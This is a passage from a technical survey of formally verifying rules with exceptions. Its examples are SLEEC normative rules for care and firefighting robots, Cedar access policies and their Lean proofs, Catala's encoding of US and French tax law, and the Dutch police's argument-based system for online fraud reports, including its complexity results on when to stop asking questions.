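| yes | yes or no | second "unless" | open within 60 seconds |
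| no | yes | first "unless" | refuse within 30 seconds |
| no | no | none, so the main rule applies | open within 60 seconds |

The cases cover every situation and never overlap, so the table already compiles the rule into ordinary constraints. A rule with n "unless" clauses has n + 1 cases, and a chain of "if … else if …" can express them in about the length of the original rule. The doubling we saw in ER-LTL does not occur. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) also formalizes such rules in logic and passes them to SAT solvers or logic-programming tools.

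The order of the clauses can still mislead an author. Another rule for the same robot requires it to call support within a minute of a fall, "unless not assent, unless emergency", with no response after either condition. In this language, a winning clause that has no response switches the whole rule off, so in an emergency the rule requires nothing, even if the user has asked for help. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent if it is not an emergency, from which most readers would conclude that in an emergency it must call even without assent. To require that call, the rule would have to end with "unless emergency then call support within a minute". The verifier correctly confirmed that the robot's design satisfies the rule as written, but this result does not establish what the robot does in an emergency.

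The robot reads the measures when the trigger occurs, and the clause that applies at that moment stays fixed. If the user is dressed when she asks for the curtains to be opened but undresses ten seconds later, the robot must still open them. Fixing the clause makes the rule easier to verify but less faithful to its intent.

### Translation to a timed process algebra

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into tock-CSP, a language that describes a process by the events it can take part in and their order. A special event, "tock", marks the passing of one unit of time. The curtain rule becomes a process that goes through these steps:

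1. Wait for a request to open the curtains.
2. Read both measures before any time passes.
3. Select a response using the chain of cases.
4. Allow at most the stated number of tocks before the response happens, then return to step 1.

To look for a conflict between two rules, the model checker FDR runs their processes in parallel, requiring them to agree on shared events and on the values of the measures. The rules conflict if the processes reach a state in which nothing can happen, or only time can pass. For example, one rule requires a firefighting drone to return home within a minute if the battery is critical and the air is below 25 °C. Another forbids it from returning home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR found a run in which the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning and both processes are stuck 47 seconds later.

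FDR can also detect that a rule is redundant by showing that another rule excludes everything it excludes. To check a robot in a similar way, engineers draw its control software as a state machine in a notation called RoboChart, and a tool translates it into tock-CSP. Refinement checking then tests whether the robot complies, meaning that each of its traces, reduced to the events in the rule, is also a trace of the rule's process with the same measure values.

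*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must call for help within four minutes of a user's fall. Its designers had let it finish its current task before calling. The verification tool returned a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help five minutes later.

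### Translation to first-order logic

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, take a different route. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, first replaces the "unless" clauses with explicit conditions. It then translates each rule into a first-order formula such as "for every request at time t, if the user is not underdressed at t, there is an opening between t and t + 30". A solver called LEGOS determines whether any trace satisfies the rules together with some further statement. The choice of statement determines the question:

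- To find out whether a rule can ever be obeyed, add "its trigger occurs". If no trace exists, the rule always conflicts with the others.
- To test whether a rule is redundant, remove it and add "somebody violates it". If no trace exists, the other rules already imply it.
- To test whether the rules are too strict, add something the robot is supposed to be able to do. If no trace exists, the rules prevent it.
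- To test whether the rules are sufficient, add a harm that they should prevent. If a trace exists, they allow it.

If a trace exists, it serves as the example. If none exists, the solver produces a proof that a program can check, and the tool uses this proof to highlight the clauses responsible. Both the trace and the proof are certificates in the sense used earlier.

Many conflicts arise only in particular situations. To find one, we must find a situation in which no rule has yet been broken but every continuation breaks one. This is an "exists-forall" question, so a single satisfiability check does not answer it directly. Feng and colleagues use the fact that every deadline in the language is an unbroken stretch of time. If an event must happen within some period, and the periods in which it is forbidden together cover that whole period, the rules conflict. A search for such cases reports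 only real conflicts but misses some that arise through longer chains of rules.

| Question | Process algebra | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| Do rules conflict? | Yes, two at a time | Yes, all rules together, but some conflicts go unnoticed |
| Is a rule redundant? | Yes, two at a time | Yes, all rules together |
| Are the rules too strict for the robot's purpose? | No | Yes |
| Do the rules allow a known harm? | No | Yes |
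| Does a model of the robot comply? | Yes | No |

The two translations can also disagree about whether rules conflict. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two more drone rules, both triggered by a battery warning. If a person is nearby, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound its alarm. Above 35 °C the rules swap responses, so both mention both events. In the process version, until a rule's required response occurs, that rule blocks any other event that both rules mention. Each rule therefore blocks the other's response, and FDR reports a conflict. The first-order version would allow the drone to do both.

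### What the tools found

For the process-algebra approach, five experts in fields such as law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote rules for two systems. The researchers added some rules of their own, and the experts then reviewed every problem the tool reported.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules added by the researchers | 4 | 7 |
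| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The experts accepted all the conflicts and redundancies as real. But the dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities, so we learn little about exceptions from them. The dressing robot's one violation involved the timing of support calls. After the user abandons dressing, a rule gives her two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. The designers had separately required every support call to go through within one minute, so a call already under way after a fall could not satisfy both. A domain expert decided to relax the one-minute deadline.

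Checking the 21 dressing rules for conflicts and redundancy took up to 2,300 seconds on a large server. With deadlines four times as long, it took up to 19,123 seconds, or over five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours. The measures can change at every tock, so the number of states grows quickly as deadlines get longer. Checking the designs themselves took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the dressing robot.

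Feng and colleagues tested the first-order approach on nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and self-driving cars. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them. The tool still found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases in which the rules were too strict, and 38 gaps in which the rules allowed something the reviewers wanted to prevent. These problems add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The tool also raised six other concerns, which the reviewers dismissed. Checking each system took less than a minute on a laptop.

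More exceptions did not mean a longer running time or more conflicts. The dressing robot in this study had 39 "unless" clauses, the most of any system, but it had the shortest running time, 20.3 seconds, and one conflict. A health-monitoring system with four "unless" clauses took the longest, 46 seconds, and a driver-monitoring system with three had eight conflicts.

The reviewers found the diagnoses understandable and said that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours. They had not built the tool, but they were all co-authors of the paper, and there was no control group. The reviewers most often repaired a problem by adding a rule (60% of repairs) and rarely by deleting one (10%).

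A second solver, cvc5, can now handle these problems. Mohamed, Feng and colleagues (2025) encoded them for cvc5 in *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers*, and it was competitive with LEGOS on the unsatisfiable ones. Their method is not guaranteed to terminate on formulas of the form "for every … there exists …", which is the form of every rule that demands a response.

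### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues give two rules for the home-care robot that show how an exception can cause a conflict elsewhere:

- Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within two minutes.
- Fall rule: when somebody is on the floor, call for help within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Without its exception, the fall rule could not conflict with the smoke rule, since both require a call. Now suppose that the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and that the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. The robot has done nothing wrong so far, yet it cannot avoid breaking a rule. The same happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. (Calinescu and colleagues say three, but if it sounds at two and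 a half minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.)

They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot at least a minute to call after a single fall, but a user's refusal then holds for only one minute. The change also fails if the sensor keeps reporting her on the floor. If it reports every 30 seconds and she refuses each time, every report starts a new one-minute ban, and together the bans cover the whole two minutes.

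Adding a measure for the smoke alarm, so that the ban applies only when there is no smoke, doesn't help in the example because the robot reads the measures when the user falls, before the alarm sounds. Deleting the words "in which case do not call for four minutes" removes the conflict, but the rules then no longer forbid the call and only stop requiring it, so the robot may call against the user's wishes. In defeasible logic, we would make the smoke rule stronger. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime guardrail that gives the smoke alarm this priority, but the revised rules don't state it, so checking those rules cannot confirm it.

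A rule file from the University of Toronto repairs a very similar fall rule in yet another way. It disables the rule and adds three new ones, the first of which makes the robot ask whether to call for help.

What we have to recheck after adding an "unless" clause depends on whether the clause has a response. A clause without a response, placed at the end of a rule, weakens the rule in the ER-LTL sense. Proofs that a robot complies remain valid, but we have to repeat any check that the rules prevent some harm. If the clause has a response, we also have to check the robot against that rule again and compare the rule with every other rule that shares an event with it.

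### Exceptions the robot cannot see

LEGOS-SLEEC detects another fault in the fall rule when checking whether the rules are too strict. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when she needs it most. The repair limits the ban to users who are responsive but refuse. The robot then needs a way to tell whether a user is responsive, which it lacked before.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep learning to detect an answer. But the formal language treats the value of a measure as available immediately, and waiting for an answer takes time. A proof that the robot complies also depends on the measured values being correct. If the robot mistakes an unconscious user for one who is silently refusing help, it can follow the rule and still leave her on the floor.

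Somebody also has to think of each exception in advance, because the sufficiency check helps only with harms that an author has written down. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say when a set of rules and exceptions is complete. They want robots to adapt their rules to individual users after deployment, but how to do this while keeping the formal guarantees is still an open problem. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses the related task of enforcing such rules on a running system.

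### Help from language models

Experts who used the process-algebra tool asked for better explanations of why rules conflict. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) respond with SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain the model checker's counterexamples in plain English. They report that this makes writing and checking rules more efficient. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) also explains conflicts, but does so by highlighting the clauses that the solver's proof used, without relying on a language model for the diagnosis.

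Using a language model to explain the conflict is fairly safe, because FDR has already found the conflict and a poor explanation cannot change the verdict. A poor explanation can still lead an author to a poor repair. The tools can test a repaired rule for new conflicts, but they would accept the "unless emergency" rule that requires nothing in an emergency. An expert is more likely to notice that mistake in a table of cases, like the one for the curtains, than in the rule itself.

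All these verdicts also depend on translating the rules into logic correctly. Feng and colleagues give a written proof that their translation is correct. Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their translator, about 700 lines of code, on every construct in the language. Such tests are weaker evidence than the machine-checked proofs that exist for some other languages with exceptions.

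## Cedar and Catala: translations of exceptions that are themselves proved correct

A program that compiles exceptions into ordinary constraints can have bugs, in which case a correct proof about the constraints may not apply to the original rules. Two languages address this problem with translations proved correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proofs for Cedar, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) language for access policies, are in Lean, and the proof for Catala, a language for tax and benefit law, is in F\*.

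### Permit and forbid

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe policies that begin with "permit" or "forbid". Each policy specifies which people, actions and resources it covers, and can add conditions after "when" or "unless". Cedar allows a request q if and only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does:

allow(q) ⟺ (p₁(q) ∨ … ∨ pₘ(q)) ∧ ¬(f₁(q) ∨ … ∨ fₙ(q))

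Here p₁(q) means that the first permit policy matches q, f₁(q) means that the first forbid policy does, and so on. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* includes a proof that the order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.

One policy permits nurses to open the medicine cupboard, and another forbids it to anyone who is suspended. Denial is the default, the permit policy is an exception to it, and the forbid policy is an exception to the permit policy. No policy can be an exception to the forbid policy, so if an inquiry clears a suspended nurse, adding another permit policy will not restore her access. Somebody has to edit the forbid policy, for example by adding "unless cleared".

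A Cedar policy's conditions can refer to the request and to stored data, but not to whether another policy matched. Two permissions therefore cannot depend on each other, so the translation needs no loop formulas. But Cedar cannot directly express section 3 of Governatori's privacy act, which makes one permission depend on another. The policy for the dependent permission would have to repeat the grounds for the other.

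### Which additions preserve a guarantee

By the formula, a new forbid policy can never grant access, and a new permit policy can never remove it. Adding a forbid policy therefore cannot invalidate a proof that a request is denied, but adding a permit policy can. The reverse holds for a proof that a request is allowed.

| Guarantee | Survives any new "forbid"? | Survives any new "permit"? |
|---|---|---|
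| No suspended nurse can open the cupboard | yes | no |
| Every nurse on duty can open the cupboard | no | yes |
| Two sets of policies allow the same requests (we add the new policy to both) | yes | no |

If a company only needs to guarantee that certain requests are denied, it can let anyone add forbid policies without a new proof. It has to recheck that guarantee only when somebody adds a permit policy or edits an existing one.

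The last row is less obvious. Cutler and colleagues use TinyTodo, a to-do list application, as an example. One policy permits every user to create lists and to see which lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Suppose we replace these with a single permit policy that excludes interns. Cedar's analysis finds a difference, because interns can no longer see which lists they own. If we limit the exclusion to creating lists, the old and new versions allow the same requests.

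Suppose we add a policy that permits administrators to do anything, and that one intern is also an administrator. The forbid policy in the old version still stops her from creating lists, but the new version allows it. The two versions were therefore equivalent but not strongly equivalent, in the sense used for logic programs. Strong equivalence is easy to test in Cedar. Two sets of policies stay equivalent, whatever policies are added to both, if and only if they allow the same requests now and their forbid policies match the same requests.

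### Missing attributes and errors

A nurse's record may have no entry for "suspended". Reading a missing attribute is an error in Cedar, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the final decision ignores any policy that produces an error. Ignoring a permit policy is safe because it can only deny access, but ignoring a forbid policy could let a nurse with an incomplete record into the cupboard. The theorem that forbid policies override permit policies still holds, because it only concerns forbid policies that evaluate to true.

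Cedar has an optional validator that prevents most of these errors. The policy author provides a schema that lists the types of people and resources and marks each attribute as required or optional. The validator rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first using "has" to check that it exists. Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that a policy that passes validation never fails because of a missing attribute or a value of the wrong type. The proof assumes that the data fit the schema and that there is a record for every person or thing that the policy or request refers to. Arithmetic overflow can still cause an error.

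But the validator cannot decide what a missing attribute should mean. It accepts both of these conditions for a forbid policy:

- when { principal has suspended && principal.suspended }
- unless { principal has suspended && !principal.suspended }

If the entry is missing, the first lets the nurse in and the second keeps her out. The same choice arose with the care-home log that had the broken sensor.

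### From policies to a solver

To prove that a set of policies never allows certain requests, Cedar's symbolic compiler translates the policies into constraints for an SMT solver. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and these solvers extend SAT solving to numbers, strings, sets and other data. The analysis works as follows:

1. Represent the person, action and resource in the request as unknowns. Represent the stored data as unknown functions, such as one that maps each person to the teams they belong to.
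2. Translate each policy into an expression whose value is "some true", "some false" or "none", where "none" stands for an error.
3. Combine these expressions using the decision rule. Only "some true" counts as a match, so policies with errors have no effect, just as in a real decision.
4. Add constraints on groups: no group contains itself, and members of a subgroup also belong to the larger group.
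5. Ask the solver for values that satisfy everything. If there are none, the policies deny all the requests in question. If there are some, convert them into a concrete request, with data, that the policies allow.

Without step 4, the solver might report a false alarm in which teams A and B belong to each other. But a constraint about all groups needs a "for all" quantifier, which makes the problem undecidable. A policy can access only a finite number of people and things, so Cutler and colleagues avoid the quantifier by stating the constraints for just those.

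This works because Cedar is a limited language. It has no general loops or recursive definitions, and its conditions can test whether something belongs to a set but cannot search the set for a member with some property. In the 2024 version, policies can multiply integers only by constants. Rego, a more expressive policy language, is based on Datalog, for which program equivalence is undecidable.

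The problem is decidable, but even proving that a single permit policy never matches is coNP-hard, because a condition can be any Boolean combination of attributes. Forbid policies only add a negation to the formula, so they don't make the worst case any harder.

The result covers all data that fit the schema, so it still holds when new facts are added, such as the hiring of a nurse. Changing the schema can break it. In another of Cutler and colleagues' examples, two policies for a code-hosting application permit writing to a repository and triaging it. An engineer merges them into one policy that permits any action in either the "write" or the "triage" group. The two versions are equivalent until someone adds a new action to the "write" group, which the merged policy permits but the original two do not.

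### What the Lean proofs cover

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved the encoding correct, but only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof for the full language. The proof shows that the compiled formula agrees with Cedar's decision rule and that the conversion in step 5 always produces a genuine counterexample. Five analyses built on this are sound and complete. Two test whether a set of policies denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two sets, testing whether they allow the same requests, whether they allow no requests in common, and whether every request allowed by one is also allowed by the other.

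An earlier attempt in another proof tool needed about 8,000 lines for part of the language, and Torlak describes the result as fragile. The new proof divides the main theorem into two simpler statements. First, if all the values are known, translating a policy gives the same result as evaluating it. Second, it makes no difference whether we fill in the unknowns before or after translating. Even so, the programs have 2,239 lines and their proofs have 21,747, which took 505 hours. The proofs exposed subtle bugs, some in the handling of errors. Extending them to each of three major new language features took between a few minutes and eight days.

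AWS tells users that a property confirmed by the analysis holds in all possible scenarios. Torlak's theorems assume that the solver's answer is correct, which the proof does not check, and that everything the policies, the request or the data refer to has a record. Torlak notes that without the second assumption, incomplete data could violate nearly every interesting property.

The software customers use is also a separate program, written in Rust. According to Lean's website, AWS generates millions of random inputs and checks that the Rust program and the Lean model give the same outputs. By 2024, such testing had found nearly two dozen bugs. The testing provides good evidence that the Rust program is correct, but doesn't prove it.

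### Speed and scale

In the 2024 tests, Cedar decided a request in about 4 to 5 microseconds for a file-sharing application and about 11 for the code-hosting one. It was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, another open-source policy language, and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. However, most of the people who made this comparison worked at Amazon. Translating an equivalence question and solving it took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

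Torlak ran a newer tool on eight example applications. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and all the queries for any one application took at most seven seconds. In three of the eight, the tool found policies that were redundant or that another policy unintentionally overshadowed. The largest example had only 15 policies, so the results do not show how the tool would perform with thousands.

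The evidence of scale is better for Zelkova, Amazon's earlier analyser. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how Zelkova translates the policies that control access to AWS itself into SMT. Torlak reports that AWS calls it a billion times a day. Its encoding is sound but not complete, and nobody has verified it in a proof assistant as Torlak did for Cedar's. The problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, probably because the policies contain text patterns and comparing two regular expressions is already that hard. Typical policies are probably far from the worst case, since AWS can run the analysis so often.

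### Catala's default calculus

A Cedar policy can only allow or deny, but a tax law has to produce an amount. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, represent each amount as a default of the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩

where c is the condition of the base rule, v is its value, and e₁ to eₙ are exceptions. Each exception is itself a default and can have exceptions of its own. To evaluate a default:

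1. Evaluate every exception. Each one gives either a value or "empty".
2. If two or more give a value, stop the whole program with a conflict error.
3. If exactly one gives a value, return that value.
4. If none does, return v if c is true and "empty" otherwise.

An empty exception just doesn't apply, but if the outermost default is empty, no rule supplies a value and the program reports an error.

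Merigoux and colleagues' main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which concerns people who sell their main home. Up to $250,000 of the gain is tax-free. The limit rises to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. It also rises to $500,000 for a surviving spouse who sells within two years of the other's death, under similar conditions. We write "joint" and "widowed" for the two sets of conditions:

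⟨ ⟨ | joint :- 500,000⟩, ⟨ | widowed :- 500,000⟩ | true :- 250,000 ⟩

| Joint? | Widowed? | First exception | Second exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | empty | empty | 250,000 |
| yes | no | 500,000 | empty | 500,000 |
| no | yes | empty | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| yes | yes | 500,000 | 500,000 | conflict error |

In the last row the exceptions give the same amount, but the program still stops because it counts the exceptions that apply without comparing their values. If the base rule covered only homes in the United States, a seller with a home abroad who met neither exception would get the "empty" error instead.

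A new exception changes nothing in cases where it is empty, so after an amendment we only need to recheck the cases where it applies. In those cases, it either replaces the old value or causes a conflict with another exception.

Exceptions to exceptions can be a trap. Suppose Congress raises the limit for joint returns to $600,000 for sales after 2030, and a programmer adds this as an exception to the joint-return rule:

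⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | after2030 :- 600,000⟩ | joint :- 500,000⟩ | true :- 250,000 ⟩

By step 3, an exception that applies returns its value before the condition of the rule it modifies is checked. If the exception's condition were only "after 2030", a single person who sells in 2031 would also get $600,000, so the programmer has to write "joint and after 2030". ER-LTL, the language for the office robot's errands, adds the outer condition automatically.

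### Translation into functional code

Ordinary programming languages have no defaults, but many have exceptions in another sense: a function can "raise" an error that some other part of the program catches. Catala's compiler uses these to represent empty results and conflicts. For section 121 the code looks roughly like this:

```
cap joint widowed =
  match only_value [ (fun () -> if joint then 500000 else raise Empty);
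                     (fun () -> if widowed then 500000 else raise Empty) ]
  with
  | Some amount -> amount
  | None -> if true then 250000 else raise Empty
```

The helper "only_value" runs each function in the list in turn. If a function raises Empty, the helper catches the error and moves on. It keeps the first value it finds, and if it finds a second, it raises a conflict error that nothing catches. The "fun ->" in front of each exception delays its evaluation until the helper calls it. Otherwise the first Empty would end the whole calculation before the helper could catch it.

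Merigoux and colleagues proved in F\* that this translation preserves types and results. If a program in the default calculus ends with a value or an error, its translation ends with the same one. While writing the proof, they found that some steps of the original program do not correspond to any steps of the translation, contrary to what they first expected. The original can simplify an exception before using it, but the translation represents the exception as a function, which it cannot simplify before calling it. They therefore proved that the translations before and after each step eventually reach the same form. The proof has about 3,500 lines and took one person-month, for a translation of about 100 lines.

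As of 2021, it left out several parts of the system:

- The earlier stages, which attach each exception to the right definition, put the definitions in order and turn sections of the law into functions.
- The later stages, which generate code in languages such as OCaml, and the libraries for arithmetic and dates.
- Some features of the language.
- The compiler itself, which contains a separate version of the translation that the developers compared with the verified one by eye.

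A bug that attached the widow's exception to the wrong definition would therefore be outside the theorem.

### Finding overlaps before they happen

The compiler accepts overlapping exceptions, and the program fails only when a case meets both conditions. This could happen under section 121, because US law usually lets a widow file a joint return for the year of her husband's death, so she might meet both conditions as we wrote them.

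We can look for such cases in advance by asking an SMT solver whether "joint and widowed" is satisfiable, and likewise for every other pair of exceptions to the same rule. We can find gaps by asking whether all the conditions can be false at once. If the conditions are arbitrary Boolean formulas, each of these questions is NP-complete.

*CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that combines a solver with testing. The tool runs the program on one set of inputs and records the conditions that determined the program's path. It then uses the solver to find inputs that would change one of these conditions, runs the program on them, and repeats the process. The aim is to detect all runtime errors, including missing and conflicting rules. The tool generated 186,390 tests in less than seven hours for an implementation of French housing benefits that has 19,655 lines, including the specification.

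Catala programs have no loops or recursion, so each has a finite number of paths. Testing every path with the solver's help could prove that no conflicts exist, but each additional condition can double the number of paths. If the search stops early, it only shows that the tested paths are free of conflicts.

Merigoux and colleagues also implemented the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the social security code. The program, compiled to OCaml, takes half a millisecond per household and powers a web simulator. They wrote it to show that public bodies could replace their old systems. At the time, French income tax ran on a system designed in 1990, which had 80,000 lines of code in its own language. The program is a researchers' demonstration and isn't evidence that the French administration calculates payments with Catala.

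### What the two languages exclude

| | Cedar | Catala |
|---|---|---|
| What determines priority | The words "permit" and "forbid" | The position of an exception in the tree |
| Levels of exceptions | Two | Any number |
| Several rules apply at the same level | They have the same effect | Conflict error |
| No rule applies | Deny | "Empty" error, or "false" for a yes-or-no condition |
| Circular rules | Impossible to write | The compiler rejects them |
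| A policy or program reads a missing fact | Cedar ignores the policy | The program stops |

These restrictions remove the choice of which defaults to apply, which was one of the two sources of hardness in Reiter's logic. Each case has one outcome, which a program can compute directly. When the medicine is due at night and the rules conflict, Cedar denies entry and Catala reports an error.

Catala's developers started with a more general design in which the program worked out priorities as it ran. They found its semantics nearly impossible to explain and the proof very difficult. They dropped it because every US and French statute they had examined had a fixed tree of exceptions. A fixed tree is reasonable for tax law, but it would not suit a contract in which one clause determines which of two others has priority.

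Both languages also work with a closed set of facts, so a fact that arrives later can reverse a decision.

### Correct translations of the wrong rule

A proof of translation starts from the Cedar policy or the Catala program, so it does not show that either one is faithful to the intended rules. Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers could check this by reading the code. They showed 18 law students the code for the first part of section 121, with one comparison deliberately reversed. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had noticed the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour course, but the other five students were willing to certify incorrect code.

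Comparing two independent implementations can help find errors. The family-benefits program gave the same results as the official French simulator on every case the researchers compared. They then read the source code behind the simulator, which belongs to a project called OpenFisca, and found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, although the law exempts them. The test cases had not revealed this error, and OpenFisca corrected it after the researchers reported it.

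Translations can also be checked against tests written by lawyers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang, a different system for French income tax, passed all 476 usable cases from the tax administration's private tests for 2018. The same paper describes small choices of interpretation in the Catala version of housing benefits that were found through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs.

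Some of these choices look purely technical. If a deadline is one month after 31 January, a program has to round to the end of February or the start of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an extension to Catala's compiler that tries to prove that the direction of rounding doesn't affect the result. If it does, someone has to decide what the law means.

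Language models can now write much of this code, which makes such checks more important. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, an older model, translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code can still encode the wrong rule, as with the translations into a planning language that Dantas and colleagues report.

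## Fraud reports at the Dutch police: conclusions that no further fact can change

The Dutch police needed a program that recognises when no later fact can reverse a decision, a requirement that did not arise for Cedar and Catala. People report online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, about 40,000 times a year, according to *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* by Odekerken, Borg and Bex. The old web form left out so much that analysts often had to contact people again with questions.

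Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, describes the system that replaced it in September 2019 and that people have since used more than 300,000 times. In one of the examples, Ann has waited three months for a product but does not mention whether she paid. If she did not pay, she is not a victim of fraud, whatever else she could add, and the questions can stop. If she did pay, the system has to ask more. It works as follows:

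1. Ann describes what happened in her own words.
2. A program searches her text for known patterns and extracts facts, which she can correct.
3. A second program builds arguments for and against seven possible outcomes, such as accepting the complaint or treating it as a civil case.
4. If a further answer could still change the status of an outcome, the system asks a question that could matter and returns to step 3.
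5. Otherwise, it gives its advice and the reasons.

The developers first tried to predict the advice with machine learning. The results were unsatisfactory, partly because the method did not account for what was missing from a complaint. The developers then worked with experts from the police and the public prosecution service to write 43 rules based on the article of the criminal code that defines fraud.

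### Arguments about a web shop

The rules use a version of ASPIC+, a framework for structured argumentation. An argument in ASPIC+ is either a known fact or a chain of rules that starts from known facts. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, illustrate it with four rules about a web shop:

- similar address ⇒ misspelling
- misspelling ⇒ deception
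- too cheap ⇒ deception
- trusted ⇒ no deception

"Similar address" means that the shop's web address resembles that of a popular shop. "Misspelling" means that the address is a misspelt version of the popular one rather than an original company name. "Trusted" means that a trustmark company has registered the shop.

One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the conclusion of any rule in the other's chain. No argument can attack a known fact. Rules can have different priorities, and an attack by a lower-priority rule fails, but the police's rules all have the same priority.

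To decide which arguments to accept, the program uses grounded semantics, a cautious method that accepts neither side of a deadlock. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes. A statement is accepted if an accepted argument supports it, rejected if it has arguments but accepted arguments attack them all, and undecided if it has arguments but neither condition holds. The fourth possibility is that it has no arguments.

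For a trusted shop with a similar address, the arguments for and against deception attack each other. The program accepts neither, so "deception" is undecided. Defeasible logic also derives neither conclusion in such a case.

### Accepted but not yet stable

Odekerken, Testerink and Bex (2019), in *A method for efficient argument-based inquiry*, introduced stability to decide when to stop asking questions. The developers first list the statements that somebody could still report as facts, together with their negations. With the rules fixed, a conclusion is stable if its status stays the same whichever facts from the list, if any, are added to the known ones, provided that the resulting set is consistent.

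Suppose we know that the shop has a similar address and is not trusted. The first two rules then give an argument for deception that nothing attacks, so "deception" is accepted. Two questions are still open, and each may be answered "yes", "no" or not at all. The table shows the status of "deception" in all nine cases.

| | Too cheap: yes | Too cheap: no | Too cheap: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
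| Misspelling: yes | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Misspelling: no | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Misspelling: no answer | accepted | accepted | accepted |

A proof from present facts covers only the bottom right cell. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is not stable, because an analyst could still find that the address is an original company name. If the next answer is that the prices are unrealistically low, only the first column remains. "Deception" is then stable, so nobody has to find out whether the address is a misspelling.

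The stricter of the two checkers for the care-home robot with the broken sensor gave stable verdicts in this sense. Sceptical consequence is a different safeguard that concerns only one set of facts, so further facts can still change a sceptical conclusion.

A conclusion can be stable without being accepted. If Ann did not pay, there can never be an argument for "fraud". If a shop is trusted and its address is a confirmed misspelling, "deception" stays undecided whatever anyone answers, so asking more questions would waste time.

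### The cost of knowing when to stop

Computing a statement's status from the present facts takes polynomial time. The number of arguments can be exponential, but Odekerken and colleagues show that an algorithm can work with sets of rules instead and finish in at most half as many rounds as there are rules.

Deciding whether the status is stable is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a set of further answers that changes the status is a short certificate of instability, which a program can check quickly by computing the new status. It is coNP-hard because it can encode whether a propositional formula φ, given as a conjunction of clauses, is unsatisfiable. Each variable of φ becomes an open question. For each clause, rules derive the clause from any answer that makes it true, and one more rule concludes ¬t from all the clauses together. A known fact supports t. Then t is stably accepted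 exactly if no answers make φ true.

Choosing a useful question is harder still. An answer is relevant if, after some set of further answers, the conclusion is not yet stable but adding this answer makes it stable. If we know only that the shop's address is similar, the answers "not trusted", "too cheap" and "misspelling" are all relevant to making "deception" stably accepted. The answer "trusted" is not relevant, because it would permanently rule out acceptance. The definition has the form "exists-forall", and deciding relevance is Σ2p-complete.

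These results are for grounded semantics. For other ways of choosing arguments, Odekerken and colleagues show that stability is at most one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than computing a status, and relevance at most two. Sometimes deciding stability is no harder in the worst case than computing a status. In Reiter's default logic, for example, deciding whether a sceptical conclusion survives every addition of listed facts is still in Π2p, because "for every addition" and "for every extension" combine into a single "for all".

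### An approximation that errs by asking too much

The police system has 15 yes-or-no questions, each of which can also be unanswered. If the answers were independent, there would be 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 combinations, but some answers exclude each other, which leaves 5,443,200. Checking all of these after every answer would be far too slow for a website.

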